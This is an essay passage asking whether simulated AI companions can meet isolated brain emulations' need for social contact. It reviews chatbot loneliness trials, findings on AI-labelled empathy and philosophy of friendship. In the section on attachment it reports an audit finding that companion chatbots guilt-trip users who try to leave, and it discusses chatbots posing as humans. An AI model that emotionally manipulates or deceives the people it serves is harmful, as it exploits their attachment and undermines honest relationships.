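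Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful sense of connection because "there's nothing there". Others think a chatbot might feel something. A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and would do so whether or not it had any. Whether chatbots have experiences would not change the results of the trials, because participants could respond only to what the chatbot said and what they believed about it.

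### Relief for a quarter of an hour

The most encouraging results come from measuring loneliness just before and after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) had people recruited online spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, texting another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about seven points both in those who talked to the chatbot and in those who texted a person. It rose by about five points in those who did nothing, and YouTube made no significant difference. However, each group had fewer than 60 people, and a stranger who has signed up for the same paid study is not a very demanding comparison for a chatbot.

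In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered questions about how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of six points during a conversation, but most of that relief had gone by the next day. Both groups became slightly less lonely over the week. De Freitas (2026) describes the relief as acute and not durable in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review of this research.

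The chatbot's manner greatly affected how much it relieved loneliness. In another experiment, De Freitas's team gave the same language model three different sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by about nine points as a caring companion and by two as a formal, unemotional assistant. When it could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, it had no effect. Participants felt much more heard by the companion, and feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's perceived competence did. People therefore don't seem to need a human listener to feel heard, at least for a quarter of an hour. Similarly, the soft tunnel calmed isolated mice for a while without giving them a partner.

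### Two weeks with Sam

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether the relief builds up over time. The participants were 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have left old friends and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Li's team instructed Sam to behave like an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

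Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC's account of the trial. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, so the chatbot helped in the short term. This fits the earlier experiments, which measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation, whereas Li measured it on day 15.

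Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam's messages showed more empathy than those of the human partners, so Sam didn't fail for lack of warmth. But the students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people become less lonely partly by caring for someone else. A fellow student can also invite somebody to a study group, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details afterwards.

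The comparison was somewhat unfair to the chatbot. The human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, and De Freitas points out that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A companion with a good memory might have done better. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement, but this was also true of those who texted a person.

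### Three and four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with it or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a questionnaire score that covers things like feeling part of a community.

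After one week and after two, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the game players did. They averaged just under 2 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the game players. The difference had disappeared by day 21, so it may not mean much. Talking to Replika may have strengthened the wish for company by reminding people of it without providing enough.

People who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see human qualities, such as consciousness, in the chatbot. Those who saw more of these qualities said Replika had helped their relationships with friends and family more, but their social health scores were no better. An emulation that had been alone for months might also readily see a mind in its companion and praise the companion without benefiting much.

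*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether they discussed personal subjects. None of this had a significant effect on loneliness. The March 2025 version of the paper reported slightly less loneliness with voice chatbots, but the revised analysis does not. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

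### Why heavy users are lonelier

Participants in that trial who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. The researchers had not assigned them to talk for longer, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked to it more.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months to find out whether loneliness or chatbot companionship came first. People who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased such use felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But emotional isolation was measured with a single survey question, and chatbot use did not predict a later decline on a broader measure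 of social connection. A third factor, such as a divorce, could also lead someone to try a chatbot and then leave them lonelier months later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Researchers suspect that easy conversations with chatbots crowd out better ones with people, PsyPost reports. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this idea among users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with their chatbots had slightly lower well-being. If the researchers' model is right, this was mainly because they spent less time with people in person. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, so unhappy people might equally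 have withdrawn from others before turning to a chatbot.

An experiment that took AI away gives better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The effect is small, and 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the result is better evidence about AI removing reasons to ask colleagues for help than about having a chatbot as a friend.

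An isolated emulation has no other company for a chatbot to crowd out, so this harm would not arise at first. The operator could cause it later by cancelling human visits because the companion seemed to be working well.

### The same words from a person

People often prefer AI replies to human ones when they don't know who wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that this advantage shrank when a reply was labeled as coming from AI. People felt about equally heard by both when all the labels were accurate, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

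In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues examined this label effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the half of participants who thought another person had written theirs rated it as more empathic than the other half did.

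Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study with 272 people and a newer language model. The label had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, so better models do not seem to have removed the effect. The label made no significant difference to how well the writer seemed to understand the participant, but it mattered more for whether the writer seemed to share the participant's feelings and to care. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports something similar for written advice, which scored lower on emotional empathy under an AI label but not significantly lower on the other kinds.

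This is a fairly reasonable response to the label. Someone who thinks a program has no feelings can still accept that it has understood the problem, but has no reason to believe its claim to be sad for them. The effect is moderate, and people in both of Zhao's groups found the replies empathic. If an operator told an emulation what its companion was, the companion would probably give it less comfort, but still some. Participants in De Freitas's experiments knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and it still relieved their loneliness for a while.

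### If the operator hides what the companion is

An operator might try to recover the lost comfort by presenting the program as a person. De Freitas and colleagues tried this for 15 minutes with a chatbot that posed as a human called Jessie. Loneliness fell by about ten points among people who believed Jessie was human, compared with seven among those who talked to a chatbot that was open about being a chatbot. But the groups are hard to compare, because the people who believed the claim started out about nine points lonelier, which left more room for improvement, and the analysis excluded the 63% of participants who were not fooled.

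That chatbot ran on a language model from 2022, and a current model would probably fool more people. But an operator would have to keep up the pretence for years, and a single mistake could make the emulation doubt everyone it knew. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an earlier finding that the more people suspected AI had edited supposedly human replies, the less empathic they rated them. Zhao's smaller replication found only a weak trend in that direction. If the finding holds, one hidden program could make an emulation's real visitors less comforting too. The operator could roll the emulation back to before the discovery, but would then have to prevent the next one. Even a perfect deception would not settle whether the contact was worth anything.

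### A companion nobody asked for

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned each person one or the other for five minutes of texting. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for an AI. An emulation that wanted human company but was given a simulated companion would probably be less satisfied than people who choose to download companion apps.

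Talking to an AI also made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first. In a 28-day study, apparently the one by Fang and colleagues, daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans if they were about personal matters. So if an emulation came to prefer its companion to human visitors, the operator could not assume that it had stopped needing the visitors, because it might only have got used to what was available.

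Attachment also does not show that a companion meets the need for company. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. An operator who updated or removed an emulation's companion might therefore cause the emulation real grief, even if the companion had never felt anything.

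Some companies already exploit this attachment. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty for neglecting the chatbot. An operator could use the same tactic to keep an emulation talking for two hours a day. A program that appeared to need comfort might also give the emulation a chance to care for somebody, which Li's students didn't have with Sam. But the emulation would be caring for something with no needs, and might feel unable to leave.

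### What would be different for an emulation

The participants in these trials had other people in their lives, so it is hard to predict what a chatbot would do for someone who had nobody. It might help more, since Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of De Freitas's experiments, says lonelier people benefited most. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked with Li on the student trial, also thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

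A survey of 1,131 Character.AI users gives less reason for optimism. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. They also had lower well-being, and using a chatbot for companionship did not seem to weaken that link. A single survey cannot show how they would have felt without the chatbot.

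The amount of contact differs too. Participants in the trials talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. In Fang's trial the average was just over five minutes and the highest was 28. The European prison minimum of two hours a day is about 23 times that average, which is too far to extrapolate safely. A joke or a habit of agreeing with everything that is pleasant for five minutes might become unbearable after a month.

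Most participants typed to the chatbot, whereas an operator could give an emulation's companion a voice, a face and a hand that the emulation could feel. This might engage parts of the brain that text does not, and bring more relief than any chatbot has. It would also make it harder for the emulation to tell what it was talking to. Most of the human participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and could compare it with real friends they had seen that week. An emulation might have only memories from before its scan to compare it with.

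These differences point in opposite directions, so the trials don't rule out that a simulated companion could help an isolated emulation a lot. But they give an operator little basis for claiming that a simulated companion can replace a person. For now, the evidence supports using one as a compensatory measure, for instance to make the hours between visits easier.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments isolated anyone for more than 15 minutes. The most useful trial would keep people alone for several hours with only a simulated companion and compare them with people who had no contact at all. Researchers could repeat Tomova and Towner's four-hour experiment on adolescents, with a chatbot in place of the phones.

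| What participants have while alone | What this group would help to show |
|---|---|
| Books and puzzles only | How much loneliness builds up when people have something to do |
| Books, puzzles and a chatbot they know is a chatbot | Whether a simulated companion helps at all |
| The same, but they think the chatbot is a person | How much it helps to believe that someone is there |
| Books, puzzles and a real person on the same text link | How far the chatbot falls short of a human |

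Besides asking participants how lonely they felt, the researchers should repeat the tests of reward seeking and threat learning, and measure how eagerly people seek company once the isolation ends. If the chatbot made people feel less lonely but they sought company just as eagerly afterwards, it would not have met their need for social contact.

Some people outside the laboratory have come closer to the right conditions. De Freitas and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Chou and others in which older patients with serious mental illness used a rule-based chatbot during the COVID-19 pandemic. These patients were probably more isolated than first-year students, but their illness and the chatbot's simplicity make it hard to apply the results to a healthy emulation with a modern companion. Replika gained 35% more users during the pandemic, according to Guingrich and Graziano, but these people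 chose to use it and could still phone their friends. Crews on long missions are a poor match because they have each other. A prisoner in solitary confinement with a chatbot on a tablet would be a much closer match.

Four hours would reveal little about what happens over months, and researchers could not ethically isolate volunteers for that long. They could instead study patients whom a hospital already has to isolate, such as those with a dangerous infection, and offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen half. All the patients would still see nurses and could call their families, so the researchers would need to record that contact too. Both groups should keep all of it, because if the hospital reduced visits to the patients with chatbots, the trial would test the effect of replacing people rather than adding a companion.

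## Whether the other party has to be conscious

Suppose a long trial found that a simulated companion prevented every measurable effect of isolation. An operator would then want to count hours with that companion towards the social floor. More measurements could not settle whether they should count, because people who accept all the results can still disagree about what contact is for.

One view, which we can call the harm view, is that contact is meaningful if it prevents the harm of isolation, so a companion that feels nothing can be enough. The partner view is that meaningful contact requires someone who can understand and care. The choice view is that an emulation that knows the facts may choose either kind of companion, and nobody else should choose for it.

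### If preventing harm is enough

The harm view fits the first part of the Essex definition, which describes meaningful contact as the interaction people need for their mental health. On this view, a companion that prevented paranoia and self-harm would have served the rule's purpose.

Research on loneliness also gives some support to the view that the other party need not be conscious. In *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* (2013), the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee cites the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who understands loneliness as perceived social isolation. He and others have linked it to raised blood pressure, weaker immunity and depression. If the perception causes the harm, a companion that seems to be present should prevent it, whether or not that companion is conscious. *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots* quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who writes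 that people who respond to a robot's appearance have a "(quasi-)social relation" with it regardless of what the robot really is.

The harm view also has a practical advantage, because a program is always available to keep someone company. Brownlee points out in *Ethical Dilemmas of Sociability* that no institution, however good, can meet a person's social needs if nobody is willing to keep that person company.

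But if harm is all that matters, the operator may not need to provide a companion. Suppose it could suppress loneliness and correct every later effect of isolation directly in the emulation's brain. Anyone who holds the harm view has to accept this as a full substitute for company. That position is consistent, but it means the social floor only requires the operator to prevent or treat the symptoms of isolation, even if the emulation is always alone.

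### A right to other people

Brownlee herself comes closer to the partner view. She defends a human right against social deprivation, by which she means a persistent lack of access to minimally supportive contact with other people. Some of her reasons concern the effects of isolation, which, like a lack of food, takes away the health and clear thinking people need to exercise any other right. But she also argues that contact is part of a minimally decent human life, so lacking it is bad in itself. That argument would still apply if a program prevented all the effects of isolation.

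Brownlee later added that people need to be needed. In *Being Sure of Each Other*, an edited discussion of her 2020 book (Cornelissen 2021), she gave the example of an older person who gets a different carer every week and so never has the chance to earn anyone's trust, or even to ask how the carer's daughter is. Brownlee concludes that people have a right to the means to try to support others, though not a right to a friend.

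A companion that isn't conscious could ask an emulation for advice about an invented daughter. The emulation might enjoy giving the advice, but it would not be helping anybody. In a review of *Being Sure of Each Other*, Collins notes that Brownlee takes her idea of belonging from two psychologists, who describe it as pleasant interactions within a lasting framework of concern for each other's welfare. A companion that isn't conscious can't be concerned about the emulation's welfare and has no welfare of its own.

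Brownlee's view of pets and machines is harder to determine. The 2013 article mentions neither. According to Coverdale's *Social connection, interdependence, and being sure of ourselves* (2022), the book discusses "non-human beings" and online contact as possible company for people so intolerable that nobody wants to be near them. Brownlee calls both "imperfect" and thinks they relieve the pain of isolation without meeting the need, but she leaves open whether they could be an acceptable way to meet it.

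Brownlee takes no position on simulated companions. "Non-human beings" most naturally means animals, and a program that feels nothing may not count as a being. If a dog is imperfect company, it would be odd if such a program were better company. But Brownlee also puts online friends, who are conscious, in the imperfect category, partly because they cannot touch each other, so the category does not depend on whether the other party is conscious.

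Coverdale thinks this undervalues online friendship, and gives the example of Mats Steen, who had muscular dystrophy and spent much of his time playing World of Warcraft. His parents were sad that he was so often alone in his room. After he died, people across Europe wrote to them, and players from several countries came to his funeral in Oslo. If the game's software had controlled all the other players' characters, Steen's evenings could have felt the same, but nobody from the game would have come to the funeral, because nobody there would have known him. On the partner view, he would have been as alone as his parents thought he was.

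A companion can be worth having without meeting the need for company. Brownlee reports that many prisoners in solitary confinement say any companion, however horrific, is better than none, but she compares sharing a cell with a deranged inmate to giving a starving person contaminated water. A simulated companion is much less dangerous, but the same distinction applies. If an emulation says it would rather have the program than nothing, that does not show that the program meets its need for company.

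### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a standard philosophical test of the idea that only experience matters. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked, including that of making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have experiences. He added that everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay out to look after others.

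Most people do refuse when asked. In Dan Weijers's *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% of participants would not plug in. But Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reversed the question, asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% stayed, and when he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, half did.

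De Brigard's version is much closer to the position of an emulation that learns its friends are imitations. Everyone his participants knew would have been part of the program, and about half of them still preferred to stay. They may have been attached to the life they had, or afraid of one they knew nothing about, so their choice doesn't show that they thought imitation friends were as good as real ones. The same preference for a familiar life probably explains part of why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, since plugging in means leaving their actual family.

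Other changes to the story also shift people's answers. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half of his life in a machine, 55% chose the machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven found that 29% of people would plug in, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects. Tanks and electrodes therefore seem to cause some of the aversion.

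None of these experiments tested friendship separately, because participants judged whole lives that included careers and achievements as well as friends. A better test of this question would keep a person's work, home and body real and replace only the other people.

### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan, in *Normative Ethics* (1998), describes a man who dies happy, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner was stealing from the company. He never found out, so if only experiences matter, nothing bad happened to him.

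Thomas Nagel raised a similar case in *Death* (1970), about a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, rather than the other way around. This is a good argument against the simplest form of the harm view. Someone who wept on learning that a friend had been a program would be weeping about the years before the discovery, and it would be strange to tell them that nothing had been wrong until they found out.

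The businessman's case is also a problem for the view that a conscious partner is enough for meaningful contact. His wife and children were conscious and understood him well enough to fool him, but they didn't love him. A companion that isn't conscious doesn't love anyone either, but it doesn't despise people or laugh at them behind their backs. Some people might reasonably prefer it to the businessman's family.

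However, a social floor can't require love. A prison chaplain who visits an unpleasant prisoner may feel no affection and still provide meaningful contact. The partner view is more plausible if it requires only that the other party be *able* to understand and care, whether or not they end up caring much. That would include the chaplain, who could grow fond of the prisoner, but exclude a program with no feelings.

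### What an informed person may choose

In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and the future of human values, objects to non-sentient romantic partners because he thinks they would make human life simpler in a way that impoverishes it. He thinks romance is about the most complicated thing people do because it entangles two minds. Each partner smiles when the other smiles and winces when the other winces. If one partner feels nothing, only one mind is involved, and this is a loss even if nobody is deceived. He imagines men and women each retreating to made-to-order partners and never having anything to do with each other again.

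One commenter replied that a partner without consciousness can still be complex. A chess computer really is trying to win, and the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. This seems right, and it has become more convincing as programs have improved. But it doesn't answer the point about sympathy, since nobody needs to worry about how the computer feels when it loses.

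Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for an emulation with no other company, because it has no life with other people to give up. He also ends close to the choice view. He would like humanity to stay together, but concedes that he can't quite argue that this wish should bind people who don't share it.

Cases of chosen solitude also support the choice view. In *What's Wrong with Being Lonely?*, Valentini describes a woman, Gertraud, who has money, freedom and plenty of chances to make friends, but wants to be left alone. Valentini sees no injustice in this, and Brownlee accepts that monks and explorers may choose isolation. If people may refuse all company, it is hard to see why they may not choose the company of a program. Coverdale mentions a family friend who became a cloistered nun, partly to deepen her connection with God. An atheist might think that nobody heard her prayers, but would be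 unlikely to think that someone should stop her.

The nun had alternatives, though. She had been a nurse and a teacher, and she still lived with her Sisters. Brownlee, drawing on the political theorist Brian Barry, says that whether isolation is voluntary depends on the range and value of the other options. If an operator offers an emulation only a program or no company at all, the emulation has not chosen the program in any useful sense. The operator should also offer contact with someone conscious, preferably before the emulation has been alone so long that it would accept anything.

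The emulation also has to know what it is choosing. Elder (2016), in *Robot Friends*, worries about patients who mistake a robot for a real friend, and recommends designs that are unlikely to fool anyone. Her example is Paro, a robotic seal, since few people have enough experience of seals to confuse it with a real one. A realistic robot baby would be riskier. An operator could similarly give every simulated companion a visible mark that the emulation can always check.

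Sparrow's *The march of the robot dogs* raises a more basic objection to what he calls "ersatz companions". He argues that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. If so, people who chose one knowing what it was would gain little from it. The chatbot trials suggest that his claim is too strong, since people who knew they were talking to a program still felt less lonely for a while.

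An emulation might want the full benefit and ask the operator to remove its knowledge that its friends are imitations. This is very nearly Nozick's experience machine, whose users choose in full knowledge and then forget. Once they have forgotten, they can't reconsider the choice. Nozick's users come out every two years to choose their next two years of experiences, which partly solves the problem. An operator could restore an emulation's knowledge at similar intervals and ask again. Otherwise, one decision made on a bad day could commit the emulation to imitation friends forever.

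### Two lives that feel the same

In *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016), Eden Lin recommends comparing two lives that feel exactly alike instead of asking people whether they would plug in. The answer then can't depend on fear of machines or attachment to one's present life. The comparison is hypothetical for ordinary people, but an operator could set one up for an emulated mind.

Suppose an emulation named Marta spends two hours a day for ten years with five emulated friends, all of them conscious, while the operator records every signal that reaches her brain. The operator then starts a copy of Marta from her saved state at the beginning of the recording and plays the recording to the copy. If the emulation uses no random noise, the copy will think, say and do exactly what Marta did. When the copy tells a joke, she hears her friends laugh because the recording includes their laughter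 at the same joke. The copy's friends are only a recording and aren't conscious, but neither she nor Marta could tell which of the two lives she was in.

Each has had 7,300 hours of what seemed to be company.

| View | Marta's hours | The copy's hours | What the operator owes the copy once she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Count | Count | Relief from the distress of finding out |
| Partner | Count | Don't count | Conscious company from now on |
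| Choice | Count, because she was right about what she was getting | Don't count, because she never agreed to a recording | A conscious alternative and a free choice |

The harm view has an unpleasant consequence. Because the copy's distress begins when she learns the truth, the simplest way to prevent it is never to tell her. A defender of the view can reply that such a policy would soon become known, and that every emulation would then doubt its friends. Even Marta would suffer, because if the operator told both women that one of them had lived with a recording, neither could work out which. This is a good reason not to deceive emulations in general, but not a reason to think the copy's ten years were worse than Marta's.

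The partner view also has a problem. At the end of the ten years, the copy's brain is in exactly the same state as Marta's. The copy is no more anxious or withdrawn than Marta, and no test of social need could tell them apart. Yet the partner view implies that the copy has spent ten years in solitary confinement. People who oppose solitary confinement because of what it does to prisoners will find this hard to accept.

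Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994) suggests a way to reconcile the two reactions. He doubts that the deceived businessman was badly off, since his body and mind would have been the same if his family had loved him. Perhaps his *life* went badly though *he* was not badly off. Likewise, the copy may have had a worse life than Marta without being worse off at any moment. If that is right, the harm view could be roughly correct about welfare and the partner view about what makes a life good.

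After the disclosure, the copy might want to keep her friends, as about half of De Brigard's participants did. But she would start asking questions that Marta never asked, and the recorded friends would continue their original conversation instead of answering. The operator would have to replace them with a program that could respond, and the replacements might not seem like the same people.

It could also introduce her to the five real friends. They would remember every conversation she remembers, though they had those conversations with Marta. They would owe her nothing, but nobody could offer her a better start, and they could get to know her.

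### Whether a program can be a friend

The partner view assumes that acting like a friend is different from being one, which Danaher (2019) challenges in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*. *Are friends electric?* explains that he starts from Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, friends who are fun and virtue friends, whose friendship rests on mutual good will and shared values. Critics say a robot can only fake the good will. Danaher answers that we can't see inside our human friends either. We believe they care about us because they consistently act as if they do, so he argues that it would be arbitrary to reject the same evidence from a robot.

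One reply is that behaviour is evidence of caring, while caring itself is something further. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* makes a related objection to Nancy Jecker, another defender of AI friendship, arguing that she assumes AI can be kind and supportive when that is the point in dispute. The businessman's case seems to support this reply, since his family's performance convinced him for life. Danaher could answer that the performance was inconsistent, because the businessman's wife and business partner behaved quite differently when he was out of the room. But a well-made companion program would have no such hidden behaviour to discover, so if the critics are right that it doesn't care, watching it would never show this.

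With other humans, we also have more than behaviour to go on. We know they have brains like ours, which developed in much the same way. This gives us a reason to trust a friend's smile that we don't have for a program trained to produce smiles.

Several philosophers take positions in between. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree, so people could already be friends with a social robot to some extent. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* argues that robots can't be virtue friends, and that people in the debate have paid too little attention to the character a good friend needs. Munn and Weijers (2023) find no good objection in principle to friendship between humans and AI, but they say there may be practical reasons to worry if it became widespread.

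A companion that really did care might be a worse choice in another way. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* claims that we should not befriend such companions, because somebody probably engineered them to care about us. An operator who built a friend to be devoted would be open to this objection, and would also owe that friend company of its own.

### Why a floor can differ from a good life

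Most of this debate is about virtue friendship, the best kind, which a social floor does not promise. The guard who chats with a prisoner about football is not that kind of friend. Danaher also argues that robots that fall short of virtue friendship can still be friends in lesser ways, and this more modest claim matters more for the floor. A program could meet none of Aristotle's conditions for virtue friendship and still be as good for a prisoner as the guard is.

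One might therefore expect a floor to follow the harm view and leave the partner view for discussions of the good life. A floor is a rule that operators must obey, so it should rest on a claim nearly everyone accepts, such as that isolation does harm. Many people would dispute that an undetectable difference in one's friends matters. An inspector can also check for signs of harm more easily than for consciousness.

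Valentini gives another reason to separate the two. She agrees that a good life requires meaningful relationships, but argues that lacking them is seldom an injustice. In another version of her example, Gertraud is a bully who complains all day, and everyone avoids her. Forcing people to befriend her would be illiberal, and the state would have to officially classify her as obnoxious, which would be demeaning. An obnoxious emulation would pose the same problem, and its only possible companion may be a program that keeps responding however it behaves.

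But Valentini's argument is about capable adults who have all the usual freedoms. Gertraud can leave her house, join a club or move to another town. An emulation can't meet anybody unless its operator connects them. Brownlee asks whether people rejected by others have somewhere else to go socially, and an emulation has nowhere else. An operator who shuts it in with a program is therefore restricting its liberty as well as failing to find it friends.

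The partner view is a reasonable guide to what the floor should require operators to offer, even for someone who thinks that emulations should have the final say. An emulation that prefers a program can still choose one when the offer always includes partners who are probably conscious, so the operator imposes no ideal of friendship on it. If the operator offers only programs, the emulation has no such choice, and the operator has in effect decided the philosophical question in the way that saves it the most money.

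An operator could object that conscious partners are expensive and that nobody has shown they make a difference. The second point is weak at present, because no trial has shown that a program prevents the harm of isolation for more than a short time. If trials did show this, the case for requiring conscious partners would rest on choice and the intrinsic value of company, and some people would not think those reasons justify the cost.

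What makes a life good is more for the emulation to decide. One emulation may agree with Yudkowsky and want friends whose feelings are at stake, while another may be happy with an undemanding program and a lot of books. An operator would not be entitled to correct either preference.

### Knowing that nobody is there

So far the operator has known which companions are empty. In practice it would often be guessing, and so would the emulation.

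Suppose an emulation and a companion program both say "I missed you." The emulation says it because it contains a working copy of the circuits that make humans say it, while the program may say it only because its training text was full of such sentences. This difference in cause gives the emulation a claim to consciousness that a copy of behaviour alone lacks. It doesn't prove that the emulation is conscious, since Mandelbaum may be right that consciousness depends on the hardware of neurons.

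Questioning the companion would not help much in finding out whether it is conscious. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which examines how far to trust machines' reports about themselves, includes test questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "What is it like to be a toaster?" If a program answers both equally fluently, its fluency is poor evidence that it has experiences.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, expect that an uploaded person's world would contain many simulated characters, some of which might be sentient. They think that very simple characters, made of a few if-then rules, probably feel nothing. For the rest, they prefer measuring internal processes to relying on behaviour, which a character could fake. They propose giving every uploaded person an extra sense that registers suffering in the characters they meet, so that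 the person can stop hurting them.

If an emulation had a working sense for detecting suffering in others, it could also use it to judge whether its friends were conscious. If the sense detected no suffering in a friend during a bereavement or a bitter quarrel, that friend probably wouldn't be conscious. But nobody knows which measurements would indicate suffering in a program that isn't built like a brain, and the emulation would have to trust the operator not to alter the readings.

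The problem gets worse as companions improve. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) contrasts human friends with pets, in that friends are cleverer, pursue their own aims and don't usually fawn on us. An operator who wanted a more satisfying companion would add these features, and some of them, such as having its own aims, would also make the companion a stronger candidate for having a mind. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) proposes that people find an AI more plausible as a companion when its mind is more noticeable. If so, operators have a reason to make companions seem conscious whether or not they are.

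Imitating a particular person may be riskier still. Suppose an emulation misses its dead sister, and the operator builds a program to stand in for her. A simple version could reuse her favourite phrases, but a better one would have to predict how she would react to news from after her death. Yudkowsky suggests in *Nonperson Predicates* that the model that predicts a human most precisely may be detailed enough to be a person itself. This isn't inevitable, since language models already predict much of what people say without copying anyone's brain. But an operator who kept improving the program could not be sure of noticing if it became a person.

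An operator that wrongly assumes a companion is not conscious may neglect a mind. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, compares this to pest exterminators who hear what may be knocking inside a sealed building, decide it was probably the wind and release the gas. If the operator makes the opposite mistake, the emulation is alone and nobody is looking for company for it.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an emulation's companion is conscious. Caution then requires the operator to give the companion company of its own and not delete it casually. But the operator shouldn't count it towards the emulation's minimum social contact, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the emulation isn't in contact with anyone conscious. Operators may complain that they have to pay to care for the companion as a person but can't count it as one. They can avoid this by using companions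 whose status is clearer, either emulated people or programs so simple that hardly anyone suspects them of feeling.

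## What counts as company for an emulated animal

Several of the arguments for giving people conscious company don't apply to an emulated mouse. Mice presumably have no concept of a mind, so a mouse can't believe that its companion cares about it, feel betrayed on learning otherwise, or make an informed choice between a program and another mouse. The evidence on animals is also better in some ways, because researchers were giving them artificial company, sometimes from birth, long before companion chatbots existed.

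### What replaces dialogue

The Essex experts asked for empathy and genuine dialogue, which a mouse can't offer in any form they would have recognised. Mice sniff and groom each other and huddle together. *The 2020 Five Domains Model*, a framework for grading animal welfare, has more general criteria. Its fourth domain covers how an animal interacts with its surroundings, other animals and people. For social species, good interactions include bonding with familiar animals of the same kind, grooming, caring for young, playing, and feeling calm in a familiar group.

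Flock animals also share the work of watching for danger. *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, a set of laboratory guidelines, explains that a flock gives sheep a sense of security as well as protection from predators. An emulated sheep has no predators, but it would probably still be uneasy if no other sheep were keeping watch.

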